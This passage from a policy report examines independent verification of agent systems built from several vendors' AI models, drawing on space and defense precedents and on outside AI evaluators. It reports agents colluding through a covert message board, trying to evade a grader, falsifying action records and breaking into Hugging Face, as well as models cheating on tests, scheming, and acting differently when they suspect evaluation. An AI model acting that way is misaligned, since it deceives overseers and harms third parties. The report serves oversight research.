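| Aerospace Corporation | The government, mainly the Space Force | All contractors' proprietary data | At the requirements | Yes | No, but the commander asks for its agreement | Rarely |
| Pentagon test office | The Pentagon; programs pay for their own tests | Any department record | Mostly after development | Yes, by testing whole weapons | It can block a test plan, but not production | Restricted since July 2026 |
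| Interoperability command | The program under test | Requirements and test data | At the requirements | Yes, as its main job | It can refuse a certificate, but others can waive it | Rarely |
| Nimrod adviser | The team that managed the safety study | The study's reports, which it did not read | At handover meetings | No | It could refuse to sign | Only through the inquiry |

### Patterns and exceptions

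None of the seven checkers gets its money from the developer, but five get it from an office that wants the system delivered. That office can cancel the work, as the Shuttle program tried to, or the checker can worry about losing business, as QinetiQ did. The Fairmont facility and the Pentagon's test office have budgets separate from the programs they examine, which protects them from those programs but not from the people above those programs. Fairmont could not afford to check every project that qualified, and the test office lost more than half its staff.

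The Shuttle's checkers found twelve severe errors while working on a contract that the program office could end. Insecure funding probably limits how much checkers examine, and for how long, more than it limits what they find while working.

Access is widest where a government customer has written it into a law, a manual or a contract. The Department of the Air Force's manual requires the program office to give the nuclear analysts all the data they need to reach a conclusion. When NASA lets a supplier hire its own checker, vague contract language can shut the agency out, for example by requiring the checker to share its results with "stakeholders" without identifying them. NASA warns that unless the contract is specific, the agency is "at the mercy of" the checker or the supplier's contact person. The Nimrod case is the exception, because the adviser apparently could have obtained the reports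 but did not read them.

Six of the seven examine interfaces between suppliers' parts. For the first GPS launch on a Falcon 9, in 2018, The Aerospace Corporation verified both the rocket and the satellite, so one organization could examine both sides of the interface. The interoperability command specializes in interfaces but sees less of what is inside each system. Outside checks of interfaces don't guarantee that developers will start to check them well themselves. In 1993, five years after outside checkers began work on the Shuttle, the National Research Council committee found that the program's process was generally good but still had gaps in how it verified interactions between subsystems.

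Early entry has both a benefit and a risk. The Shuttle's developers agreed that regular contact with the checkers had helped them find or avoid errors beyond those in the formal reports. But the National Research Council committee worried that a team that valued consensus so highly could stifle individual objections, although it found no case of this. Late entry is partly unavoidable for the Pentagon's test office, which needs finished weapons to test, but the Nimrod adviser had no such reason to wait for handover meetings.

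Several of the checkers can withhold something the customer wants, but someone else can usually proceed without it or grant an exemption, so it matters who controls exemptions. According to NASA's *Tailoring IV&V project selections*, the agency's chief of safety makes the final decision on any change to the requirement for independent verification. The interoperability command does not have the final say on waivers of its certificates.

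Most of the detailed findings became public through outside investigations by a National Research Council committee, congressional auditors or a government inquiry. This makes it hard to rank the arrangements by results. The Shuttle's checkers may look more productive than the nuclear analysts only because researchers could count the checkers' findings.

### Six requirements

These patterns suggest that checkers of a system built from several companies' parts need:

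1. access to every supplier's part, in the version that people will use
2. a mandate to examine the whole system, including the interfaces
3. money that the organizations being checked cannot withdraw
4. expertise that lasts longer than one review
5. a decision that waits for their findings
6. a rule for which changes require a new check

The Aerospace Corporation probably comes closest to meeting all six. The Nimrod adviser had access and could refuse to sign, yet still did the job badly. The list is therefore a minimum, and it does not cover diligence.

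Expertise is easy to underrate because it belongs to particular people. NASA told the National Research Council committee to judge whether the Shuttle program needed independent checking, but not to evaluate the contractors who did it. The committee found this difficult because the case for continuing depended partly on those contractors' abilities. Intermetrics' staff had worked on Shuttle systems for an average of 6.7 years and on aircraft electronics or software for 14.9. They had also acquired or built tools for the Shuttle's unusual programming languages. The Aerospace Corporation offers what its vice president Nygren (2026), in *AFCEA Luncheon*, calls "depth on demand": it keeps specialists its programs can call on when needed.

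The nuclear manual has the clearest rule for changes. The developer can test an update itself only if the update does not change nuclear code and the Safety Center has independently decided that it is unlikely to affect nuclear functions. The manual also exempts software from Air Force certification if the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy has qualified it for its own equipment, but only if the software runs in an environment identical to the one in which that agency qualified it.

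AI models would often not meet that last condition. A vendor may have tested its model thoroughly, but with different instructions and tools, and without another company's model sending it messages.

### A purchasing system with three vendors' models

Suppose a company that makes irrigation equipment automates its purchasing. Vendor A's model plans what to buy, vendor B's reads suppliers' documents, and vendor C's writes and runs the code that places orders. The company rents all three models as online services and wrote the software that connects them, so it is the integrator.

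The company needs 5,000 valves. It instructs B's model to report the part number and price, so the model leaves out a note that the supplier sells valves in boxes of 50. A's model plans an order for 5,000. C's model writes code that enters 5,000 on the supplier's order form, which counts boxes, and the company buys 250,000 valves. Each model did what the company asked, and each vendor's tests could have missed the problem. It is an integration defect, much like the mismatch of units that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter.

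To find such defects, a checker would need material from all four companies:

| Material | What each vendor holds | What the purchasing company holds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves | The weights of its own model | None |
| Logs | Records of its own service | Messages between the models, the code that ran and the orders |
| Prompts, the instructions that a model receives | Any instructions it adds itself | The instructions for each role |
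| Update schedule | When its model changes or goes out of service | When the prompts and connecting software change |

No single party can grant full access. The purchasing company can share its logs and prompts, but it can't provide access to A's model. Vendor A can provide that access, but it doesn't have B's weights or the code that C's model ran. The vendors may also be competitors, so each would want assurance, as rival rocket companies would, that the checker would not pass its secrets to the others.

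Even with every vendor's weights, a checker could not audit the models the way nuclear analysts audit source code. The Air Force's manual says analysts should be able to understand and audit all source code easily, including code that a program generated, but nobody can look through weights for the line that deals with boxes of valves. The checker could still keep a fixed copy of each model and test it as often as necessary.

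The logs and prompts would probably be enough to explain what went wrong with the valve order, and the purchasing company holds most of them. Weights would matter more if the checker were looking for sabotage or for behavior the model seldom shows. If anyone could download B's model, the purchasing company could also supply the weights and decide for itself when to update the model.

The company could reduce the amount of checking by borrowing another part of the nuclear manual. A weapon's program office must trace each critical signal from a person's decision to the action on the weapon. It must list every component on the path, what each could do to the signal, and what protects the signal. The purchasing company could trace an order the same way, from a manager's request to the payment.

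That exercise might lead it to add a simple program, outside all three models, that blocks any order costing more than the manager approved. This program would stop the valve order, whichever model or prompt was responsible. A program that compared only quantities would not stop it, because both the request and the order form contain the number 5,000. The checker would still have to examine how the blocking program works with the rest of the system, including whether C's model could write code that bypasses it.

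The other requirements are harder to meet. The company that would hire the checker also wrote the prompt that left out the box size, so it would be paying for a review of its own work. It could commit the money in advance for a fixed period, so that it could not end the contract over an unwelcome finding. It could also wait for the findings before allowing real orders, or allow only small ones in the meantime, much as the interoperability command certifies some systems with conditions.

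Keeping expertise would be harder. The Shuttle's software took years to learn, and a vendor might replace its model sooner than that, so the checkers would mainly need to know the purchasing system and how such systems fail.

### Sixty-four possible systems

The company may also want to be able to change vendors. Suppose it considers 12 models, four for each of the three roles. A checker could test each model in its role. But a complete system uses one model in each role, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible systems, and any of them could have an integration defect.

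When a vendor updates one of the 12 models, the checker has to reopen its reviews of 16 systems, because the updated model can be combined with any of four models in each of the other two roles. If the same four models are candidates for all three roles, the checker has to reopen its reviews of 37 of the 64 systems after an update to one model, since the other 27 do not use it.

The company runs one system at a time, so it could have only that one checked. This would be much cheaper, but the company would have no checked replacement if a vendor withdrew its model. Even then, if each of the three vendors updated its model four times a year at evenly staggered intervals, the system would change every month, and a six-week check would always finish after the system had changed again.

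Combinatorial testing, which McLean applied to the military's Link 16 network, offers a compromise. The checker could test enough systems that every two models in different roles work together at least once. There are 48 such pairs, and 16 well-chosen systems cover them all. After an update to one model, the checker would need to retest only the four of those 16 systems that use it. But some defects may depend on all three models. If a defect appears in only one of the 64 systems, the checker has a one in four chance of testing that system.

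These counts also assume that everything else stays the same. If the company had two versions of its prompts, there would be 128 systems.

The nuclear manual's rule for changes would save less work here than it does for conventional software. Engineers can often show that a software update does not change a particular section of code. An update to a model may change the weights it uses for every task, so it is hard to show in advance that it cannot affect orders. A workable rule might require automated tests after every update and a full review when the company adopts a new model or gives an existing one more authority. The checker should decide which applies, because the vendor and the company both have reasons to call an update minor.

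NASA's standard similarly requires checkers to follow changes to the software and consider whether each one alters their risk analysis. The agency's reason is that changes often have "ripple effects throughout the system".

These checks work only if the vendors announce their updates. The purchasing company would also need each vendor to keep the old version available during the check and tell the checker what changed. The company could ask for these terms before signing a contract, but it would have much less influence once its purchasing depended on the models.

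### The missing customer

NASA and the Pentagon are each powerful enough as customers to make access a condition of a contract. They often pay for the development, and a supplier that refuses may lose its most important buyer. The irrigation company may be one of thousands of customers for each model, so a vendor could refuse its request and lose very little. Other customers may want the same access, but each negotiates alone, and none has authority over all three vendors.

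The irrigation company is also buying services rather than paying for development. The same arrangement limited NASA's access to Boeing's Starliner, even though NASA was a far more important customer to Boeing than the irrigation company would be to any AI vendor.

Hiring an experienced checker would not solve this. The Aerospace Corporation already offers commercial firms independent verification of space software and help operating autonomous systems safely. But it can see rival rocket companies' data because it works for the government. A private client could not give it the same access to three AI vendors' data.

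A customer powerful enough to demand access from suppliers can also cut back its own checkers, as the Shuttle program office and the Pentagon both did. Whichever organization takes the customer's place for agent systems would need enough influence to obtain access from every vendor, and the checkers would need protection from that organization too.

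## Organizations that already test AI systems from outside

Several outside organizations already test AI companies' models. Among the best known are the private groups METR and Apollo Research and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They can examine a model's internals mainly because its developer agrees to it, and they lack the backing of a powerful customer that NASA's and the Pentagon's verifiers have.

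### METR's money and the developers' terms

METR is a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations fund most of its work, and a contract with the European AI Office funds a small part. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts free use of their models. *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, records about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026.

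No developer can cut METR's budget, which gives it more financial independence than most of the space and defense checkers had. But a developer can refuse access the next time, and usually has some control over what METR publishes. The terms varied during 2026:

| METR's work | What METR received | The developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, June | Use of two versions of the model, its unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it |
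| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment risk, October | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact the review or veto it |
| Assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, November | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, published in November | Use of the model and some internal information | Anthropic could edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text |

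Anthropic did not use its veto in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic used its powers much more the next month. To avoid helping other AI developers, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

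METR has also publicly disagreed with a developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Anthropic's risk reports work much like safety cases, with METR as an outside reviewer. Unlike QinetiQ on the Nimrod, METR read the document it was reviewing. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find gaps in its argument but will probably miss false statements about the system, like those in the Nimrod reports.

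METR has no power to delay a release. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on March 12, when the model was already on sale. METR was earlier with Claude Mythos 5.2, dating its observations to September 23, nearly seven weeks before it published them (METR, 2026). Anthropic had time to act on those observations, but it alone decided whether to release the model.

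METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The arrangement resembles IEEE's integrated form of verification, in which outside checkers work beside the developers.

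Anthropic has made a similar arrangement with the consulting company Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR from a quarrel with a leading AI company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying them.

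METR does similar work at OpenAI, and its October 2026 review of the company's system for monitoring its own agents found gaps.

### Apollo Research and the government institutes

Apollo Research specializes in testing whether models deceive the people who supervise them. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, because it schemed and deceived so readily in tests. Anthropic released a later version after more training. This is nearly an example of a developer delaying a release because of an outside finding, but Anthropic was correcting problems in the early version anyway, so it is unclear how much difference Apollo's advice made.

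The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests models before and after release, and the UK government reports that developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

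One of these tests measures how long the institute's staff take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, but the staff still got around the safeguards of every system they tested. The UK government presents the institute's report as evidence for decision makers, not as policy recommendations. The institute can therefore tell a developer and the public that a safeguard is weak, but its findings do not by themselves delay a release. The institute also helps fund METR, so the two organizations are not entirely separate.

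In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the US AI Safety Institute, test their models before and after release. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. One of its findings resembles an integration defect. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the center had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center's testers combined these weaknesses with an attack that hijacked the AI model and could then take over the computer the agent was using, although OpenAI's other protections had seemed to make the weaknesses harmless. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

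That case shows the value of testing a whole product instead of the model alone, although a single company had built the product and could fix it. The US government can also influence releases directly. The AI newsletter thezvi reports in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI at first offered that model only to users the White House had approved. Approving early users is different from making a release wait for a tester's report.

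### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate. The three published their findings in August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

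OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. For an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs, the specified weakness could not produce the flag, so those tasks were impossible.

OpenAI meant to isolate each agent in its own sandbox. But the sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal store, which did not hide one user's activity from other users. Agents discovered they could leave messages there in the names of folders they created. This was an integration defect in the test setup, because the sandboxes and the store could each work as designed and still let the agents communicate.

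#### What the investigators received

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on July 29, more than two weeks after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice, for six days in all. The team received:

- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning
- a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
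- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers
- free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000

The return visits gave the investigators a more complete sample. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this check, they estimated that they had slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

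OpenAI also limited the scope to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behavior, or whether it was part of a pattern. OpenAI had disclosed that agents had used unauthorized message boards since May and had broken into more of the company's systems after July 13, but both were out of scope.

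The team also could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR had just proposed that investigators of such incidents should be able to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

#### What about 1,200 agents did together

An agent with an impossible task started the main message board late on July 8 to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it and had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. The agents spent days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have.

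About 1,200 agents eventually used the board. One, which had a larger budget than the agent that started it, gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and learn how the scoring worked. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task so that others could learn from the result, which an agent working alone could not have done.

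The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs, which might explain the scoring. On July 10 one agent found working login credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents could run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. In their recorded reasoning, they recognized that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group.

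Most of the agents stopped running early on July 12, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed most of this. A single agent might have tried to cheat, but testing it alone could not have shown how hundreds of agents would divide the work or persuade each other to take risks.

#### How far to trust the findings

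Three people had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze in six days, too many to read themselves. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. The analyst agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent's use of stolen credentials but did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

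This is a weakness in technical independence. The National Research Council committee advised testing a shared tool before relying on it, but testing a model's honesty is much harder than testing a flight simulator. Another company's model would have been more independent, though OpenAI might not have wanted a competitor's model to process its data.

Some of the evidence was also false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they might have missed more careful falsification.

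OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune (2026), and the investigators had not seen it beforehand.

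Wijk and colleagues also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again had affected some of their judgment calls, though they stood by their conclusions. Unlike QinetiQ, METR had no fee to lose, but its dependence on access created a similar pressure.

All the agents used OpenAI's models, so one company could supply all the transcripts. If three companies' agents had shared the board, investigators would have needed records from each company, and one refusal could have left a large gap in the evidence. The investigation also came after the damage. Testing before release might not have prevented that damage, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

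### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a fuel sensor, an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic tried to measure this effect in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results changed little, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

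A good result may therefore mean to an outside tester that the model behaves well everywhere, or only when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model suspects 95 out of 100 tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves one time in ten when it suspects nothing. There is about a 60% chance that it would behave well in all five remaining tests, so the tester would probably find no problem. This example is close to a worst case, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behavior.

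Knowing about a test can also make behavior worse. The ExploitGym agents falsified records because of what they believed about the grader. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on METR's software tests that METR considered none of its estimates of the model's ability reliable. METR was estimating how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

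Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported wider doubts about both the science of these evaluations and the evaluators' independence. *Loss of Oversight*, a study for the UK institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examined how monitoring AI systems in use and investigating incidents could also become harder. It drew on 25 expert interviews.

Records of ordinary work are probably better evidence than staged tests, because the model is less likely to treat ordinary work as a test. In the irrigation company's purchasing system, the checker would use the logs of real orders, but would see a failure only after it had happened.

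### Several companies' models in one system

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it knows more developers than most outsiders do. But none of the publications it lists from 2025 and 2026 reports a test of a system that combines different companies' models. Each investigation and risk review among them covers one developer.

The AI Village, which the non-profit Sage started in 2025, is a public experiment with such combinations. Agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and work toward goals such as raising money for charity. People can watch the models interact, but this is a demonstration, not verification. To find out whether a failure came from a particular combination, a tester would have to repeat the same task many times, replacing one model at a time.

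Publishing the results of a joint test could also be difficult. If every developer could redact its own non-public information, as OpenAI and Anthropic could in METR's work, the published description of a fault between two models could omit details of either model's part in it.

The four organizations meet only some of the six requirements for checking a system built from several suppliers' parts. METR's donors and the two governments provide money that a developer cannot withdraw, though a government can cut its own institute, as the Pentagon did with its test office. All four have expertise that carries over from one model to the next. But they generally negotiate access with one developer at a time, and none has a mandate to examine every supplier's part of a combined system. They can advise against a release but have no authority to delay it.

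They also lack a firm rule for when a change requires a new test. METR tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Apollo's warning concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4. Early testing gives a developer time to correct problems, but someone then has to check whether the findings still apply to the version customers will use.

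## Proposed verifiers for agent systems built from several vendors' models

Six kinds of verifier could examine agent systems that combine several companies' models. Their supporters designed most of them for a single model or developer, so the table shows how each would probably work with several vendors.

| Checker | Who would pay | How it would get access to rival vendors' models | What it would examine | What it could stop |
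|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifier | The company under review | By law under a bill in Congress; by agreement in California | One developer under the bill; possibly a whole system in California | Nothing itself, but under the bill it could alert the government |
| Professional auditor | Usually the company under review | By agreement with each developer | One developer's models and practices | Nothing, but it could refuse a favorable opinion |
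| Government laboratory or research center | Taxpayers | By law or agreement | Whatever its mandate covers | Whatever the law allows |
| Standards body | Its members, or companies that want a certificate | It would seldom need any | Mainly the messages between parts | A certificate |
| Reviewer hired by the integrator or customer | The integrator or customer | Through vendor contracts | The assembled system | The launch, if the client agrees to wait |
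| Insurer | The customer, through its premium | Through the customer's contracts | The assembled system, as far as it affects insured losses | Insurance cover |

### What the law already requires

Existing rules on outside evaluation mostly apply to model developers. The most specific is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but lets developers do this themselves. Signatories to the code also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. A signatory can skip the outside test if it can show that a model is no riskier than a comparable one already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

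Evaluators may well be scarce. The European think tank interface urged the EU and its member states to use grants and competitions to help create a market for outside assessment, so that there could be enough evaluators to meet demand.

The code places no duty on the irrigation company in the purchasing example, because the company only rents its models. The AI Act regulates companies that build systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but buying valves is not on its list. California's 2025 transparency law also applies to large developers, who must publish and follow a plan for managing risk but need not hire an outside evaluator.

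The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, is a political declaration with no legal force. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers of the most capable models promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The promise must also be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could keep it without giving evaluators more access than they have now. The declaration recognizes that everyone in the industry has responsibilities according to their role, which could include integrators, but only developers specifically promise to support outside evaluation.

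The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. But the signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which could help integrators compare models before combining them.

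### Private verifiers with a government license

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, and the government would withdraw the license of any company that got poor results. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods than a government agency could develop alone.

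Fathom, a non-profit policy organization, promotes a similar model and calls the private checkers independent verification organizations. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version in which verified companies would gain public trust and more legal certainty. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in a Fathom statement that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

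#### California and other states

California has enacted a weaker version of this idea. As first proposed, SB 813 would have given companies civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Lawmakers later removed that protection. Under the final version, which became law on September 9, 2026, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Companies do not have to hire verifiers, and a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for approving them.

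Removing immunity was probably sensible, because a carelessly issued certificate could otherwise have left injured people without compensation. But it removed much of the incentive to volunteer. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the law and a companion bill creating a registry of AI auditors were "the first step" toward a system in which audits are more often required or expected.

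SB 813 covers AI systems as well as models, so an integrator that combines several vendors' models could hire an approved verifier to examine the whole system. However, the bill gives the verifier no right to see inside the vendors' models.

Other states have done less. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program in May 2026, according to Fathom. The Virginia General Assembly ordered a study of the idea in *Chapter 426*, with recommendations due by November 1, 2026.

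#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

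The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies this requirement to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needed. The verifier would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, as the National Research Council committee had wanted the Shuttle's checkers to do.

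The verifier could not stop a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

The main objection is that developers would choose their own verifiers, who might compete by being easy to satisfy. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by comparing it to financial auditing, in which companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But companies generally select and pay their auditors, so the comparison does not answer the objection.

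To deter lax verification, the bill would require the department to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. QinetiQ faced no comparable penalty when it signed off the Nimrod safety case. The threat is weaker than it looks because catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier could keep its license for years. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

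Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen. Such records matter even more for agent systems, because a checker may need messages from several companies to reconstruct a failure. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years, but this does not cover an integrator's everyday logs.

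The bill would do little about most integration defects. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not "materially contribute". After an integration defect, each vendor could argue that its own model had done what the integrator asked. Developers also cannot foresee every combination. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) lists the difficulty of predicting how people will use AI systems among the main obstacles to outside assessment.

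### Auditors with graded levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to establish auditing of AI developers as a profession. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly advised OpenAI on policy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance, so that anyone reading an audit would know how much confidence it deserves:

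| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited outside testing, with heavy reliance on what the developer provides | The best current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the developer's statements, and a review of the whole company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

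Outside reviews currently differ so much, even within METR's work at Anthropic, that a published level would be useful for making the differences obvious. Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the conditions under which its findings remain valid, and the findings to expire when those conditions change. Few of the space and defense checkers had such a clear rule.

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is less suited to systems with several vendors because it audits each developer as an organization. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this shift from models to the companies that build them. Even good audits of every company would leave nobody responsible for how their models work together. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn against judging a whole system by evaluating one part in isolation, and an integrator that relied on separate audits of its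 vendors would make that mistake.

Auditors could extend the method to integrators. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes assessing a system at every stage, along with the people involved in each stage. This approach better suits a product assembled from several vendors' models. Integrators would then have to persuade every vendor to cooperate, because the auditors have no legal right of access.

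There are also too few auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. AVERI does not plan to make up the shortage itself. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a research institute that will run some pilot audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million at launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies.

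### A government laboratory or research center

A public body could examine rival companies' models without wanting to sell a competing one. The closest precedent is The Aerospace Corporation. A similar center for AI could run several vendors' models together, keep specialists for years and be publicly funded. The think tank interface has suggested that European governments consider setting up or expanding their own evaluation bodies, with the UK AI Security Institute as one example.

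Brundage and colleagues object to relying entirely on governments, which may lack the expertise, capacity and agility to keep up with AI companies. A research center could partly answer this objection by employing people outside the civil service, as The Aerospace Corporation does. Political control is harder to avoid, and the center would need legal protection for its budget as well as its existence, as the cuts to the Pentagon's test office showed.

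An AI center would also need authority over vendors. The Aerospace Corporation gets its data because the government buys the launches. The center would need either a law with an access clause like the FRONTIER Act's or a government that bought enough AI services to insist on such a clause. Even then, it could examine only a small share of the agent systems in use, so it would make most sense for hospitals, power grids and other places where a failure could hurt many people.

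### Standards and conformance testing

Agents from different companies need a common way to exchange messages. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, and Google created Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass tasks to each other. The non-profit Linux Foundation now hosts both projects. In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents.

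Conformance testing avoids much of the access problem because a tester can check whether an agent's messages follow a standard without seeing the model's weights. A company can also rerun automated tests after every update. Of the six proposals, it is probably the cheapest per system checked.

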